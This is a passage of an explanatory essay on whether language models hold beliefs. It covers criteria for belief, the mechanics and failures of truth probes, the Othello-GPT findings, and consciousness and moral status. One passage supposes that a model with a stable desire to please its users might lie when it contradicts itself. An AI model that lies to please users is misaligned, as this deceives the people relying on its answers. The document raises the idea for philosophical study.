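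| An assistant that stores the closing day but never uses it | Doesn't believe it | Doesn't believe it | Doesn't believe it, because the state has no role |
| The chess program that brings its queen out early | Believes that it should | Has only a few of the typical dispositions | Doesn't believe it, unless some inner state has that content |

Block's objection refutes the claim that belief is nothing but behaviour, but it gives little reason to doubt that a real model that behaves consistently has beliefs.

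A model with 70 billion weights can't store $10^{60}$ replies, so if it handles conversations that nobody has had before, it must compute its replies from something more compact. Consistency on a short test is much weaker evidence of such computation. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes a behaviourist approach and infers models' beliefs from the accuracy and logical coherence of their multiple-choice answers, but a small look-up table could pass a test of that kind.

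### Four criteria for an inner belief

If belief requires an inner state, researchers need to know which states would qualify. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs, such as well-known facts. Otherwise it couldn't help to explain why the model does so well.
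- **Coherence.** If the state marks a sentence as true, it marks the negation as false and a paraphrase as true. It also covers combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity.** The model marks truth in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

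Suppose researchers find a pattern in the museum assistant's activations that is present for true statements about opening hours and absent for false ones, and that reverses when they add "not". The pattern is therefore accurate and coherent on this subject. But it fails on uniformity because it doesn't track the truth of statements about ticket prices, and it fails on use because erasing it doesn't change the assistant's answers or bookings. So although the assistant contains information about the closing day, this pattern is not a belief about it.

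Another example shows why accurate information doesn't count as someone's belief unless that person uses it. A man forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. His forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what his uncle says, but they aren't his uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on his own bad predictions.

Two of the criteria, accuracy and uniformity, are open to objection as conditions on belief itself. Someone whom an evil demon had deceived about everything would still have beliefs, but they would fail the accuracy criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that *reasonable* beliefs might be a better standard in philosophy, but reasonableness is harder to test. Uniformity depends partly on researchers' tools, since a better method might find one system where a simple method finds several. Herrmann and Levinstein also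 admit that a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense. The criteria are therefore best read as a guide to finding beliefs that researchers can measure, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that every believer must meet them.

### How a probe works

To look for such a state, researchers feed a model many sentences that they have labelled true or false. For each sentence, they record the activations at one layer, which form a list of thousands of numbers. They usually take the activations at the last word, because a model of this kind processes text from left to right and only the last word's activations can reflect the whole sentence. The probe never sees the sentence. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

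$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1h_1 + \dots + w_nh_n + b)}}$$

Here the $h$s are the activations, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is high for true sentences and low for false ones. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. A sentence with activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would give a total of 2 and a $p$ of 0.88, while one with activations of 0.2 and 1.0 would give −1.1 and 0.25. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far each sentence's activations lie along it.

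The result is not necessarily the model's credence. Training penalises the probe for its own errors, so the probe, like the nephew with his uncle's advice, may extract accurate probabilities from activations that the model uses differently.

### Two early methods that failed

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks as probes on about 6,000 labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. The probes did well even on subjects left out of their training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for Meta's LLaMA 30B and tested it on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the range of accuracy across three layers. Guessing would score about 50%.

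| Statements tested | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, after training without the added negations | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training with negations from the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

These probes had apparently found something that coincided with truth in the original statements, since a probe that had found truth itself would not do worse than chance just because a statement contained the word "not".

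Collin Burns and colleagues had developed a method that needed no labels. It uses pairs of a statement, $x^+$, and its negation, $x^-$, and trains a probe to minimise:

$$\bigl(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\bigr)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. But a probe that gives 0.97 to every sentence without "not" and 0.03 to every sentence with it scores 0.0009, which is nearly perfect, even though it ignores truth. The probes that Levinstein and Herrmann trained did roughly this. At the last layer, they gave an average of 0.97 to the plain statements and 0.04 to the negated ones, and their accuracy across layers was 50–57%. Burns and colleagues had reported accuracies often above 80%, but mostly on other kinds of model and with longer texts, such as film reviews. Accuracy was 62% on the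 one model in their study with the same design as LLaMA.

More training data would solve only part of the problem. Researchers can label only settled claims, and most of those are widely believed, so a probe might detect popularity instead of truth. Requiring the probe's probabilities to be coherent doesn't rule this out, because the probability that a claim is both true and widely believed and the probability that it isn't both add up to 1, just as the probabilities of a claim and its negation do.

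### What later probes have found

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found clearer results in larger models. The activations for true and false statements separated along a line, and moving them along it could change whether the model treated a statement as true. But the direction that worked for plain statements about cities differed from the one that worked for negated statements, which counts against uniformity. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that may explain the difference. Bürger's team found two directions, one that tracks truth in general and another that tracks truth but reverses for negated sentences.

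Suppose, for simplicity, that each direction contributes +1 or −1. A true plain sentence gets +1 on both and a false one gets −1 on both, so a probe that adds them separates the two perfectly. A true negated sentence gets +1 and −1, and a false one gets −1 and +1. Both sums are zero, so the probe cannot tell them apart. If the probe gives the second direction more weight, it will misclassify negated sentences more often than not. The early probes showed this pattern.

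Mendozza and Søgaard tested large models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They probed both the main stream of activations passed between layers and single *attention heads*, the components that move information between tokens. The large models met the accuracy criterion well. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Training probes on diverse data produced directions that worked across subjects, so uniformity was also better than in earlier findings. Coherence was only moderate. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging, and they conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard accounts, such as a minimal functionalism.

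These findings answer the objection that probes detect patterns models never use. They don't fully resolve the worry about popularity, because a model might also rely on a pattern that tracks what most people accept. Moderate coherence needn't undermine the framework either. Dies and colleagues found almost no exact coherence, but they treat departures from it as something to study, not as a reason to abandon the framework. But probes have given mixed results on implanted facts, so a "true" reading from one probe is not enough to establish a belief.

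### Why internal evidence depends on behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers can't identify a belief from a model's internal states alone. Their main example is the difference between belief and *acceptance*, the philosopher Michael Bratman's term for treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. An accountant who budgets for a doubled rent accepts that the rent will double, but might refuse to bet his own savings on it. Acceptance changes with the stakes, while belief should respond to evidence and otherwise stay the same across situations.

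A claim that a model merely accepts could also be accurate, coherent with other claims, present across subjects and used, so a probe that found it would not show that the model believed it. To find out, researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence and see what the model did. The same applies to a fragmented mind, which might hold a belief in some situations and not in others. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience, in which someone who studied only an ostrich feather would not work out that birds can fly.

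This is a strong argument against relying on probes alone, but it doesn't show that belief consists in behaviour. Even if we need behaviour as evidence for belief, belief could still be an inner state, just as measles is an infection that doctors diagnose from symptoms. Tests of use already involve behaviour, since researchers alter an internal state and observe the output. Researchers could also run a probe while they vary the stakes, although Friedman and Duede point out that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself.

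Behavioural evidence also has gaps. Levinstein and Herrmann note that a model can respond to anything in the prompt, and even to what the prompt leaves out, so no wording can reveal what the model "really" thinks apart from the conversation. Friedman and Duede respond partly by asking a different question, whether a model is safe to use. They think researchers can often predict this by studying its behaviour across many settings, without deciding whether it believes anything. That may be right for many practical purposes, but it doesn't answer the philosophical question.

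### Goldstein and Levinstein on representation and action

Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of whether ChatGPT has a mind into two parts. They argue that language models represent the world, but that it is still unclear whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

They take five conditions for representation from philosophical theories: the inner states must carry information, cause behaviour, support sensible reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a selection process. Much of their evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it the rules or a board. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

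The researchers edited the activations to change the state of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. This is evidence that the model itself uses a representation of the board, rather than the probe working out the board from a record of the moves. The model also hadn't just memorised games. Its training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and it did equally well on those games.

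As evidence of structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment on GPT-3, which had only ever processed text. Researchers gave it examples that paired names for reds with the numbers computers use to encode colours. It could then name blues from their numbers, so its colour concepts seem to relate to each other much as the colours do. On selection, they treat training as similar to evolution because it keeps weights that reduce prediction error.

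The evidence is mixed. Other researchers found that Othello-GPT seems to choose moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Friedman and Duede add that probes give very different results depending on whether researchers label squares "black" and "white" or "mine" and "yours", so a probe may reflect the researchers' concepts more than the model's. A model can also represent something without believing it. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that a believer might need to mark some representations as true and use that mark, and say they can't fully answer whether models do this.

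They reject the idea that a system limited to text can't act, since a person who lived entirely through text messages could still have beliefs and desires. They find the most striking new evidence in coding agents, which break a task into steps, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes the bug is in a certain file and wants to fix it.

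But they see three complications. An agent's goals come from the user, each session starts fresh, and training may have given it a patchwork of tendencies instead of a unified set of goals. The first seems the least serious for belief. A taxi driver goes wherever her passengers ask, but her beliefs about the roads are still her own. The third is harder to dismiss, because an interpretationist can't work out what an agent believes without some idea of what it wants.

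Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. If small changes in a prompt produce very different behaviour, it is hard to interpret the model as one agent pursuing one goal. They suggest that each session might be a separate agent, or that the model might have a stable desire to please its users and its conflicting statements might be lies. The second suggestion needs independent evidence of what the model believes, because without it anyone could explain away every contradiction as a lie.

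They conclude that the question is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can inspect every internal state of a model but have much less behavioural evidence than they have for people. Friedman and Duede's argument weakens this advantage, since access to every activation doesn't by itself reveal which activations play the role of beliefs.

### Consciousness and moral status

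The assistant that never slips might have an inner state that meets all four criteria but no conscious experience. Interpretationists and most representationalists would say it has the belief anyway, since their conditions for belief don't include experience.

Schwitzgebel argues that consistent behaviour isn't enough for belief. He imagines someone who says that plaid dungarees are hideous and avoids them, but who feels secret delight on seeing them, or experiences only the sound of a trumpet. People would hesitate to say that this person finds them hideous. A paralysed person who had all the right thoughts and feelings but couldn't act on them would still have the belief. He also argues that when people ask what a friend believes, they want to know what she is thinking and feeling as well as what she will do.

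Schwitzgebel's examples are more convincing for beliefs that involve taste than for beliefs about a museum's opening hours, which hardly anyone has feelings about. They also mostly concern experience that conflicts with behaviour, which a system with no experience cannot have. Schwitzgebel accepts that intuitions about such a system probably differ, and he has no strong objection to a version of superficialism that counts only behaviour. He expects machine consciousness to remain an open question for a long time, because every test for it relies on a disputed theory. Meanwhile, he expects people to find it convenient to talk about what robots believe\* and to forget that the asterisk distinguishes this from ordinary belief.

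None of this makes belief sufficient for *moral status*, which something has if it matters morally for its own sake. Goldstein and Levinstein connect the two through desire. On one account of well-being, satisfying someone's desires benefits them and frustrating those desires harms them, so people might be able to harm a system with desires. They add that more may be necessary, such as consciousness. On this account, a belief about the museum's closing day wouldn't give the assistant any claim on its users. A desire for visitors to see the exhibition might, but whether models have desires depends on the same dispositions to act that Goldstein and Levinstein consider unsettled.
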